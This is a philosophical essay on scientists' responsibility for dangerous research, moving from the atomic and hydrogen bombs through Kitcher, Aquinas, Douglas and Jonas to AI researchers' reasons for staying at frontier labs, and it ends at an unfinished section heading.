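The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted Bridgman's essay in 1948, directly after a lecture by Oppenheimer. *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948) is best known for the line that the physicists had "known sin". In the same lecture, Oppenheimer said that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science", and that making scientists responsible for how their science is used did little more than tell them to be "properly uncomfortable".

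Oppenheimer also said that no scientist does research, or refrains from it, because of its likely benefits or dangers. But Rotblat had already left Los Alamos by then, and in 1949 Oppenheimer signed a recommendation that the United States not develop the hydrogen bomb, because of the harm it might do.

Taken together, these physicists were making three arguments, and a scientist can accept any one of them without the other two.

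### Knowledge as a good in itself

1. It is good to know how the world works, whatever anyone does with the knowledge.
2. This good is normally great enough to outweigh the harm that may follow.
3. Sound research produces such knowledge.

Therefore, scientists should normally go on with research even when it is dangerous.

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls people who argue like this "the scientific faithful". He points out that they already accept some moral limits. None of them would breed children and raise them in controlled environments to separate the effects of nature and nurture, however much they might learn. So they agree that knowledge does not outweigh the rights of experimental subjects. It is hard to see why it should outweigh the lives of people outside the laboratory, who have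 agreed to even less.

Kitcher also argues that scientists seek significant truths rather than just any truths, and that what counts as significant depends partly on people's practical interests, past and present. Since money, time and talent are limited, a physicist who picks one problem leaves others unsolved. The value of knowledge is therefore a good reason to do research but a much weaker reason to do a particular dangerous project, unless scientists couldn't learn as much from any other.

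The atomic bomb is a poor example for those who defend dangerous research for the knowledge it yields. Oppenheimer told his Los Alamos audience that he did not think any of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from the work. Two weeks later, in *Address to the American Philosophical Society* (1945), he said that the work had involved little fundamental discovery. The value of knowledge can justify the nuclear physics of the 1930s far more easily than it can justify turning that physics into a weapon.

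If the harm could be permanent, the argument may even favour restraint. Human extinction would end human inquiry, so someone who values knowledge for its own sake should be especially unwilling to risk it. The same person could still accept a large risk of ordinary harm, such as an accident that closes a laboratory, if the discovery were important enough.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

1. A scientist should give up a piece of research because of its consequences only if those consequences can be seen to be bad on balance.
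2. Nobody can predict the consequences of research well enough to see this.

Therefore, no scientist should give up research because of its consequences.

Kitcher tests this view with an invented case in which research would reveal that cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish in the right proportions causes an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. Even people with strong faith in science might agree that the researchers should stop, but they would add that the case is very unusual and that the consequences of nearly all research are unpredictable.

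The dangers and benefits of most research can't be weighed in advance, but that argument does not help a researcher who has already named the harm. Teller called the bomb terrible before the first test. The General Advisory Committee warned about the hydrogen bomb's power in 1949, and Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political terror from AI. None of them could have predicted everything that would follow, and they might have argued that the benefits would be greater. But that would require weighing known dangers against expected benefits, which is impossible if the argument is right.

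A scientist can also fail to foresee a use by not looking for it. Kitcher thinks researchers may ignore practical consequences only when they can justify their lack of interest. If it should be obvious that others will misuse the results, a researcher who claims to be merely curious is at the very least deceiving himself. Kitcher quotes Tom Lehrer's song about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, in which von Braun says that where the rockets come down is not his department.

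Not knowing the consequences of research is also easier to accept when people can correct their mistakes. If a new pesticide turns out to kill bees, a government can ban it, and farmers can keep using other products of the same chemistry. Over many such projects, the unexpected benefits accumulate and people can limit the unexpected harms. This reasoning fails if a single harm could be permanent, because nobody would still be able to fix it. Researchers who don't know whether their project carries that risk therefore have a reason to find out before going further.

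### Scientists discover, society decides

1. A discovery does not settle how people will use it.
2. The public and its government have the right to decide on its use, and scientists have no special right to do so.
3. A scientist who withholds a discovery makes that decision for them.

Therefore, scientists should make discoveries and disclose them, and leave decisions about their use to society.

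In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), the mathematician Jacob Bronowski argued that people who tell scientists "you should not have invented this" are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. His model was Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, which told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible but left the decision to him. Bronowski thought the only man who had made such a decision himself was the spy Klaus Fuchs.

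The argument has some force, because nobody elected the physicists. It also allows scientists to oppose a project openly. In 1949 the committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, and Truman, who had the authority to decide, rejected its advice.

But sometimes making a discovery largely determines whether it will be used. If anyone could make a huge bomb from groceries, then once the recipe was published, society would have almost no say in whether it was used, because somebody would eventually try it. Testing can have a similar effect. Proving a hydrogen bomb design meant exploding one, which would show the world that it could be done, and most of the committee did not want that. Running an autonomous AI system to find out what it can do is already a way of using it.

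The argument also fails when the people who are supposed to decide do not know about the discovery. Teller saw that the public needed the facts, but he expected the government to release them only when the military situation permitted. The American public learned about the atomic bomb after the government had dropped one. Bridgman's remark about the people who called for the bomb has the same problem if he meant the American people, who could not have called for something they had never heard of. If he meant the individuals who urged the government to build it, they included Szilard, who was a scientist.

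Scientists also influence the decision through the options they prepare. Wellerstein writes that the bomb project's scientists put enormous effort into making the weapon deadlier and none into showing how a demonstration might end the war without bloodshed. Some of them proposed a demonstration, but nobody did the technical work that might have made it look realistic, so Truman could hardly have chosen it. In his memoirs, Teller said they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman.

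### Kitcher's case for holding back

Defenders of free inquiry often appeal to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Kitcher replies that Mill was mainly protecting people's freedom to decide how to live, so Mill's principles may count against research that would reduce that freedom for others.

Kitcher's example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some role in society. He supposes that the question is so difficult that the evidence will probably be indecisive, and that a reliable assessment would give the claim a probability of about 0.5. But most people are biased in favour of the claim and will treat the same evidence as making it nearly certain. The group will then lose public support and perhaps self-respect, while a finding of equality would do little to improve its position. On these assumptions the research can be expected to harm the group, and Kitcher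 concludes that scientists ought not to do it. He suspects that some research on race and sex differences meets these conditions.

The harm in this case comes from what people believe, unlike the harm from a bomb. But in both cases the expected gains have to be weighed against the expected losses, and bias may distort the weighing. Researchers attracted to a technically sweet weapon may overestimate its benefits, just as a prejudiced public overestimates the evidence for inequality. Kitcher doubts that it will help for researchers to examine their consciences. He expects those drawn to these questions to find ways of denying that his conditions apply, however sincerely they reflect.

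He nevertheless opposes banning such research, because people would assume that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth and the prejudice would get worse. This objection is much weaker for weapons research, since suspecting that a recipe for an explosive exists is less dangerous than having it. A ban could still drive the research into secret laboratories, which would make it harder for the public to make decisions about it.

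Aikin and Talisse find Kitcher's proposal inadequate. They point out that research programmes require people and institutions to commit in advance, often for many years. A laboratory could not work well if its staff had to reconsider the whole project every time its expected benefits changed. This is a good reason to ask about the dangers before the work starts and at agreed points later on, but it does not justify failing to ask, as Wilson and Feynman later realised.

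### Bad forecasts and the cost of waiting

Defenders can reply that scientists forecast poorly and that fear would have stopped much valuable research. They are right about the forecasting. When physicists learned about nuclear fission in 1939, many thought building a weapon would be left to the next generation, but the United States used one six years later. Robert Serber was sure in 1950 that the hydrogen bomb would never work. But both mistakes made the danger look smaller or more distant than it was. If forecasts are unreliable, scientists should be as suspicious of reassuring ones as of frightening ones.

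Kitcher considers a related objection, that people in earlier centuries could have used his argument to stop Galileo or Darwin. He answers that Galileo and Darwin were working against the biases of their time, whereas research claiming that people are naturally unequal benefits from the biases of ours. This answer works less well for dangerous technology, because the people who object to a new technology may themselves be biased against it, as some of Darwin's opponents were against evolution.

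Restraint can also cause deaths. If a pause delays a treatment by a year, the deaths of patients it would have saved matter as much as deaths from a weapon. Kitcher's examples show how uncertain such benefits are. When he wrote, scientists had known the molecular details of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century without developing a successful treatment from them, while genetic knowledge had already helped doctors diagnose cystic fibrosis earlier. Regulators approved the first gene therapies for sickle-cell disease in 2023, so the basic knowledge did lead to treatments, but only after more than half a century.

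Someone who defends dangerous research by saying that nobody can foresee the uses of research cannot also count the lives that a particular project would save. They can say that medical research saves lives on average, which is reasonable if the project resembles the average one. Whether to delay it then depends on how large the danger is. Suppose the research will save a million lives a year once it succeeds, and a year's delay would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The delay would save eight million lives in expectation and lose one million. If it removed only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation and still lose a million, so the research should go ahead on schedule. These numbers are invented, and real disputes are difficult because nobody knows the true ones. People also disagree about whether a delay would remove the danger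 or merely let someone else do the research first.

### What would defeat the presumption

The defenders' arguments support a presumption in favour of inquiry. Most research could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the people who want to stop a project should have to explain why. Kitcher would abandon research only when its social consequences are clearly bad. That seems right when people could repair the damage later, but it is too permissive when the damage might be permanent, because clear evidence may come too late to prevent it. When a project poses a serious but unproven danger of permanent damage, the researchers should have to explain why it is safe to continue.

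A critic who wants research stopped should be able to describe how it would lead to harm, in enough detail for other experts to check, and some experts who do not share the critic's general outlook should find the account credible. If imagining a catastrophe were enough, an inventive critic could stop almost anything. The case for restraint is stronger if the result would itself bring the harm close, leaving governments or other scientists little chance to intervene. Holding back also has to do some good, which depends partly on whether others would do the research anyway. People who love a problem are poor judges of its dangers, so someone else should help decide whether the critic has made the case.

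The General Advisory Committee could meet most of these demands in 1949. Its members could describe the harm and how it might come about. They had more trouble showing that American restraint would help, and Acheson rejected their case on that point.

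## The view that a scientist should resist the pull

A scientist can accept that most research should go ahead and still think that scientists should resist their fascination with dangerous problems. Some people think so because they regard giving in to curiosity as a fault of character, much like greed. Others see nothing wrong with curiosity itself, but think it makes people underestimate risks. The two groups often give the same advice, but they disagree about what has gone wrong and therefore how to fix it.

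### Curiosity as a fault of character

The idea that curiosity is a vice is old. Augustine, writing as a bishop in Roman North Africa around the year 400, listed it in *The Confessions of St. Augustin* among the temptations he still had to fight, and called it by a biblical phrase, "the lust of the eyes". He distinguished it from the love of pleasure: people seek what is beautiful, fragrant or soft for pleasure, but out of curiosity they seek the opposite, just to find out what it is like. For example, they rush to see a mangled corpse, turn pale, and then dread seeing it again in their dreams. Augustine thought the same craving led people to investigate hidden workings of nature that it did them no good to know. He no longer went to the circus to watch dogs chase hares, but he admitted that a chase in an open field could still distract him from a serious thought, as could a spider catching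 flies at home.

Technical sweetness is closer to what Augustine called pleasure than to what he called curiosity, because it depends partly on the elegance of the design. Teller's years of work on an ugly hydrogen bomb design that would not burn fit his idea of curiosity better. But Augustine's main complaint was that curiosity distracts people from God, and he was not worried that it would lead to deaths.

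Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, defined the fault more carefully. *Question 167. Curiosity*, from New Advent's translation of his *Summa Theologiae*, holds that knowing the truth is good in itself, and bad only because of something that comes with it, such as pride or a plan to misuse it. But people can want to know the truth in a disordered way, which Aquinas calls *curiositas*. They are guilty of it if they study something in order to sin, or neglect a study they have a duty to pursue, like priests who read stage plays instead of the gospels. They are also guilty if they learn from a forbidden source such as demons, study nature without relating it to God, or take on questions beyond their ability, where they easily fall into error.

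The corresponding virtue is *studiositas*, or well-ordered study. In Aquinas.cc's *Question 166. Studiousness*, Aquinas makes it part of temperance, the virtue that moderates the appetites for food and sex. People naturally want to know things, so they have to restrain that wish. But study is tiring and people naturally avoid effort, so *studiositas* also includes keenness, though Aquinas considers the restraint more essential. A scientist with this virtue may work as hard as anyone else, but she can also stop pursuing a question when she has a good reason to.

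In *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity* (2012), the philosopher Neil Manson says he thinks curiosity is still a vice, even for people who don't share the religious commitments behind that view. He calls the matching virtue epistemic restraint, which means refraining from seeking knowledge. He argues that philosophers have neglected this virtue partly because they see themselves as seekers of knowledge and assume that seeking it is good.

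Manson separates several things that can make an inquiry wrong. One is the process. A man who tastes a substance to learn whether it is poisonous is harmed by the tasting, when he could have learned the same fact safely from a reference book. The Japanese army's Unit 731 is a far worse case, because its scientists learned about biological weapons by infecting Chinese civilians and cutting some of them open alive. An inquiry can also be wrong because of its content, and Manson's main example is private facts about other people. A recipe for a weapon seems at least as good an example, since it stays dangerous however safely somebody discovered it. The purpose matters too, and so does the social context, as when a man at a child's funeral asks her father what a porcelain figurine is worth.

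This does not make all risky research wrong. Manson says that a virtuous person will not *needlessly* endanger herself or others. He gives no formula for deciding what is needless, which he says takes practical wisdom.

Manson imagines two chemists, Brad and Tina, to show that purpose matters separately. Both are trying to find out whether a substance causes pain when swallowed, and neither harms anyone by doing the research. Brad wants a way to torture prisoners without leaving evidence, while Tina hopes the substance will help to cure bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Manson thinks we might say that Brad shows a deep moral failing.

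A critic can reply that motives do not make acts wrong. If Tina may run the experiment, then the experiment is permissible, and Brad is simply a bad man running it. The critic is right that stopping a safe and useful project because the researcher enjoys it too much would lose the knowledge and protect nobody. But motives are also evidence of what people will do next, and Brad will hand his results to torturers. Suppose a third chemist just wants to know the answer and has no plan to hurt anyone. If the substance turns out to be an ideal instrument of torture and she can't stop and leave the result unpublished, her curiosity is a fault, even though her first experiment was innocent.

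### Curiosity as a source of bias

Curiosity can also distort judgement even when it is innocent. A researcher who longs to see the result of an experiment may fall into motivated reasoning about its safety without noticing.

Manson mentions a virtue that protects against this, intellectual sobriety, which he takes from the philosopher James Montmarquet. Intellectually sober inquirers do not let excitement or the love of knowledge lead them to believe things without evidence. Manson sets this virtue aside because it restrains belief rather than inquiry. In dangerous research, though, it is difficult to restrain one without restraining the other, because the belief at stake is often that the next experiment is safe enough to try.

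Curiosity may not in fact bias how people judge danger. Teller is an awkward example for those who think it does. Fermi thought he was too hopeful that the hydrogen bomb would work, but Teller had called the atomic bomb terrible while he was still helping to build it. Loving a problem may make people too confident that they can solve it, without leading them to believe the solution is harmless.

If the problem is bias, researchers can keep their curiosity, but they have to either stop relying on their own estimate of the risk or re-examine the danger more carefully. Some do change their minds, as Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, did about its dangers.

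### A researcher who judges the risk correctly

A hypothetical virologist wants to know whether a certain mutation would let a virus spread through the air. She loves the problem. She estimates that her experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill a million people, and independent reviewers arrive at the same figure. They all agree that nobody could use the answer to save lives. She goes ahead because she cannot bear not knowing.

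Her estimate is correct, so bias is not the problem and the reviewers have nothing to fix. Her fault is that she wants the answer more than she cares about the thousand deaths she would cause on average. Aquinas could say that her wish to know is disordered, and Manson could say that she endangers other people needlessly.

Now suppose that only the risk is different, and the chance of a pandemic is so small that no sensible person would worry about it. The scientist still enjoys the problem and has still judged the risk correctly. Anyone who objects to curiosity only as a source of bias should be happy for her to continue. So should Manson, unless the scientist is neglecting something more important. Augustine would still object, because she wants to know only for the sake of knowing, but few people today would think that reason enough to stop her.

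The dangerous version of the case is plausible. Teller in 1945 and Hinton in 2015 both gave their interest in the work as a reason for doing it, though each had already named a danger in it. Both had other reasons, but it is not clear that more accurate information about those dangers would have stopped either of them.

The two faults need different remedies. An independent panel that estimates the risk can correct a biased researcher, who may be grateful for it. The virologist in the dangerous case already agrees with the panel, so she needs either more self-control or someone with the authority to stop her.

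### Negligence and recklessness

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas describes what scientists owe other people, without asking whether curiosity is a vice. She starts from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent, using the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definitions. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one without knowing it but should have known.

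Douglas's example is a man who sets fire to a field one dry summer to clear the brush. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knows it may spread and doesn't care. Either way, he is to blame when his neighbour's property burns. But not every risk is unreasonable. She says a driver may speed through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not for the fun of it.

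These terms fit the two accounts of curiosity fairly well. Feinberg's list of ways to be negligent includes looking at a risk too hastily and being wilfully blind to its size, which are mistakes one would expect from someone who badly wants an experiment to go ahead. The virologist who judged the serious risk correctly is instead reckless, like a driver who speeds for fun. Robert Wilson and Richard Feynman, who never asked whether to stop when Germany surrendered, described something closer to negligence. Whether Hinton's answer in 2015 amounted to an admission of recklessness depends on how much his own research added to the danger and whether the likely benefits could justify it.

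Douglas argues against the view, which she finds in Bridgman, that scientists must be free from having to consider their work's consequences outside science. She agrees that a professional role can sometimes release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes, although most other people should report a crime they learn about. But this exemption works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime, and nobody has the corresponding job in science. To do it properly, overseers would have to follow each project from beginning to end and have the power to change the scientists' decisions at every stage, which would take away the scientists' independence. Douglas concludes that scientists must either think about the consequences themselves or let somebody else control their work.

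She also gives an example of scientists doing this well. Before the first atomic test, some people at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hans Bethe studied the question and concluded that this was impossible. Douglas asks who but the scientists immersed in the project could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. The check is no less valuable if Bethe enjoyed the calculation, and someone who thinks he was wrong to help build the bomb can still admire it.

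Douglas's standard is less demanding than it sounds, which matters because individual scientists are busy, specialised and often junior. It requires them to foresee only what a reasonable person in their position would foresee, and she points out that they already spend much of their time discussing the implications of their work with colleagues. She accepts that the extra thought may slow science down, just as careful driving makes a journey longer. She also thinks the vast majority of research programmes should continue, though researchers may have to change how they carry them out.

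The objection is stronger against a junior researcher's duty to refuse or protest than against a duty to think. A doctoral student may see a danger and be able to do nothing about it except leave. Part of the answer is that the profession owes more than its members do individually. Douglas (2018), in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, argues that both the minimum standards and the ideals are more demanding for the scientific community than for individual scientists. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, similarly argues that individuals may have no guidance on how to balance producing knowledge with serving society, and that the two can be reconciled at the collective level. A laboratory could, for instance, appoint someone to hear the student's warnings, with the power to halt an experiment. If it doesn't, it is unfair to put most of the blame on the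 student.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

Douglas tells scientists to weigh harms against benefits, but says little about how to weigh them when forecasts conflict. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The book is commonly credited with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it will happen. The book's central command, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* (2018) prints in German, is to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

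Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear". According to Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, people judging a technology that might lead to catastrophe should give more weight to the worst case than to the benefits they hope for, because possible irreparable harm outweighs speculative promises of progress. In *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas hoped that people would believe his warnings and act on them, so that the warnings would turn out to be false.

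This makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. He is right that a successful warning may look like a false alarm. But the disaster also fails to happen when the danger never existed, so someone who wants credit for averting it should be able to say what people did differently because of the warning.

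The usual objection to Jonas's rule is that it would forbid nearly everything, since people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any discovery. How much the rule forbids depends on how much extra weight it gives the worse forecast. Suppose a project has a 99 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 1 percent chance of doing 5,000 units of harm. Ordinarily, the expected good is 99 and the expected harm is 50, so the project should go ahead. If harm counts double, the figures are 99 and 100, so the project should stop. If harm counts infinitely, any project with any chance of causing harm has to stop.

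Giving extra weight to permanent harm forbids nearly everything only if the weight is infinite, and nobody needs to accept an infinite weight. Jonas's rule is also meant for catastrophes, so it need not apply to an experiment that might at worst burn down a laboratory. However, defenders of a finite weight have to say how large it should be. One possible answer is that it should be large enough to correct for bias. If fascinated researchers typically report half the true risk, doubling their estimate corrects the mistake. But this gives no reason to double an estimate from people with no stake in the project, whereas someone who thinks permanent harm deserves extra weight for its own sake would double both estimates.

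Even a well-chosen weight helps little when either choice could lead to catastrophe. In the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the General Advisory Committee feared the weapon itself, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the Soviets alone would have it. Both could claim to be listening to the worse forecast. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly warns, about research that people can use for good or harm, that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm and too much lets fear constrain research. It recommends making oversight or constraint proportional to the risk. That is sensible, but the choice of response then depends mostly on whoever estimates the risks.

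### The wrong of running the risk

People who worry about human extinction usually emphasise the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. But extinction could also be a moral failure. If an asteroid that nobody could have stopped killed everyone, that would be a terrible misfortune. If an experiment killed everyone after its designers had recognised the danger and gone ahead for no good reason, the designers would also have wronged the people who died.

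Jonas thought that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. Joseph Rotblat similarly wrote in 2002 that by acquiescing in nuclear deterrence "each of us is taking part in a gamble" with the survival of civilisation (quoted in Pomper, *In Memoriam*). This spreads the blame very widely. A voter who puts up with the policy does take part in some sense, but much less than a physicist who designs the warheads and could do other work.

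On this account, a scientist who needlessly runs a 1 percent risk of extinction has wronged everyone on earth even if the disaster never happens, just as someone who speeds through a city for fun has been reckless even if they hit nobody. Most of the people put at risk had no say in it. If the disaster did happen, nobody would be left to hold the scientist responsible, so any judgement that could make a difference has to come beforehand.

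A sceptic may say that calling extinction a moral failure counts the lives at stake twice, since they are the only reason it is wrong to run the risk. The lives do explain why the risk is so serious, but counting only lives can give different advice from also considering who creates the danger. Suppose a project would itself create a 1 percent risk of extinction but remove a 2 percent risk from another source. Someone who only counts lives should approve of it, while someone who thinks it is worse to create a danger than to fail to remove one may hesitate, at least without the consent of the people affected. Calling extinction a moral failure does not settle which of them is right, but it does make it harder for the designers to treat the 1 percent risk as if they had no part in creating it.

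### Rotblat's call for a pledge

Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, and half a century later he asked other scientists to commit themselves in advance. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) complained that scientists often do fundamental work without much thought for its effect on society, and that many still tell themselves science is neutral. He called for guidelines on ethical conduct, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", which he thought especially valuable for people starting out. He also wanted scientists to expose governments and companies that hide the purpose of their research. He admitted that they could suffer badly for this, and named Mordechai Vanunu, who had gone to prison for revealing Israel's nuclear weapons programme.

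In the same lecture he read out a statement by Bethe, who was then 88. Bethe called on "all scientists in all countries" to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. He said individual scientists could still influence events by withholding their skills. Bethe knew what he was asking them to give up, because he had helped to build the atomic bomb and had consulted on the hydrogen bomb.

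Rotblat wrote in 1999 that taking an oath on receiving a science degree would at least have an important symbolic value, and might get young scientists thinking about the wider issues. The US student branch of Pugwash, the movement of scientists against nuclear weapons that shared his Nobel Prize, had already written a pledge. People who sign it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment" and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they take action.

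The promise about intended harm does little to counter the pull of technically sweet problems, since a curious researcher usually doesn't intend to harm anyone. The promise to think first is more relevant, because it reverses the order that Oppenheimer described in 1954. But it only requires thinking, so the virologist who judged the serious risk correctly could keep the promise and go ahead anyway.

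A case for an oath, published by British Pugwash (2003), goes further and revives the idea that curiosity can be a fault. It approvingly quotes Francis Bacon, who wrote some four hundred years ago that people should seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life" and not for "pleasure of the mind". Taken literally, this would rule out much harmless mathematics. It is more plausible as advice to put benefit before pleasure when the two conflict.

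Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist, rejected the pledge in 2002. He held that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral and that ethical questions arise only when people apply it. Like Oppenheimer in 1948, he argued that nobody can predict what research will lead to, citing cloning as an example. In the 1960s, biologists put nuclei from older cells into frog eggs to learn whether genes are lost or permanently switched off as an embryo develops. The frogs that grew were clones, but that was incidental to the experiment. This unpredictability is a good reason not to blame those biologists for every later use of cloning, but Douglas would not blame them either, since she holds scientists responsible only for what they foresaw or should have foreseen.

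Wolpert's hardest question was whether anyone would now praise Western scientists for their lofty moral position if they had refused to build the atomic bomb and Germany had built one and won the war. Rotblat could hardly dismiss this, because he had joined the bomb project out of fear of a German bomb. He left once that fear had gone. A refusal that depends on the circumstances, like his, is less open to Wolpert's objection than a promise never to do weapons work, but it also gives the scientist more room to find excuses.

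Bethe's appeal would avoid the problem if every scientist in every country refused, because nobody less scrupulous would be left to do the work. In practice, only some would refuse. Suppose only a hundred people in the world could carry out a project and thirty of them sign a pledge not to. The project stops if it needs eighty people, but if it needs fifty, it goes ahead without the thirty who were most worried about it, and it may be more dangerous as a result. If the most careful physicists had all stayed away from Los Alamos, the others might still have tested the bomb, perhaps without first working out whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

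## The view that staying in dangerous research can be justified

Some researchers at AI companies put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more but keep working there. They usually defend this with one of four arguments: someone else would do the job, rivals will build the technology anyway, a researcher can make it safer from inside, or the benefits outweigh the risk. All four depend on facts, so the same argument can be sound for one researcher but not for a colleague. Curiosity isn't part of any of them, though a researcher who loves the work has an obvious interest in finding one of them convincing.

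### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a frontier AI company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

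Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints the seven posts in which Coxon explained his resignation. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, then discussed why people who believe AI could kill everyone are still building it. He thought many at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". In his last post he asked other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took this as a call to follow his lead, but Coxon did not ask anyone to resign.

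According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up that money is some evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. He also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He was worried about where the pressure to move fast would lead.

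Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about AI that improves itself.

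Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also replied, in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks was explaining why the companies carry on, which is not quite the same as defending it. Stanciuc infers from Hubinger's reply that he has decided the reasoning is good enough to keep working under, and she may well be right. Hubinger came closest to giving a reason when he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best.

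### Palisade's interviews

Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Two of them disagree most directly about whether the companies can stop.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that he would leave if he did not believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that he thinks the companies would keep building these systems without him. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. He told Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, that anyone doing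 something very dangerous should "just slow down".

Palisade admits that the twelve are not a representative sample. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, helped build the company's information security programme and is now executive director of Palisade Research. He says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

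The interviews can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers think like Nanda or like Irving, because a researcher who stays for the good salary and fun problems was unlikely to volunteer for them. They are more useful for learning which arguments thoughtful insiders find convincing, though one interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the lab pays her.

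### Someone else would do it

Nanda's remark that the companies won't stop if he leaves is a version of Hinton's "normal excuse". People who argue this way often conflate two claims: that their own contribution is too small to matter, and that someone else would make it if they didn't.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover criticized both arguments in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. One bean makes no noticeable difference to anybody's lunch, so each bandit can tell himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

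Glover's bandit example addresses the claim that one researcher among thousands is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else would take the place of a researcher who quits. If another hungry bandit is waiting to replace each one who goes home, the villagers still lose their lunches. Glover thought that such cases depend on what a refusal would change, including its side effects. A bandit who walks away might, for instance, make the others uneasy or show the next recruit that walking away is possible.

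Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had already described a case with almost none of these complications in 1973. George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

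If only results count, George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams denied that this was obvious. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, rather than for what others do. Telling George to set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever that would produce better results treats him as a mere channel for other people's projects, which Williams called an attack on his integrity. The case tests the replacement argument with every fact in its favour, and many people still feel that George has a reason to refuse.

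People disagree about how much weight that reason deserves. It seems possible to respect George's refusal if it would kill one extra person, but if it would kill a million, it starts to look self-indulgent to put his integrity ahead of their lives.

Taking the job helps only because George dislikes the work and will do it slowly, which is not true of most people who use his argument. A researcher who finds a problem technically sweet is much more like the zealous rival. If she leaves, her replacement will probably care less about the problem and work less hard on it, so by the same reasoning she should leave.

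The argument also depends on the replacement coming soon, being about as capable, and not leaving a gap somewhere else. A company that hires from a competitor leaves the competitor with a vacancy. Companies don't seem to regard their best researchers as easy to replace, if Altman was right that Meta offered some of his staff $100 million to move. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the companies are afraid that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. The argument is more plausible for a junior engineer whose job had five hundred other qualified applicants.

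### An invented example

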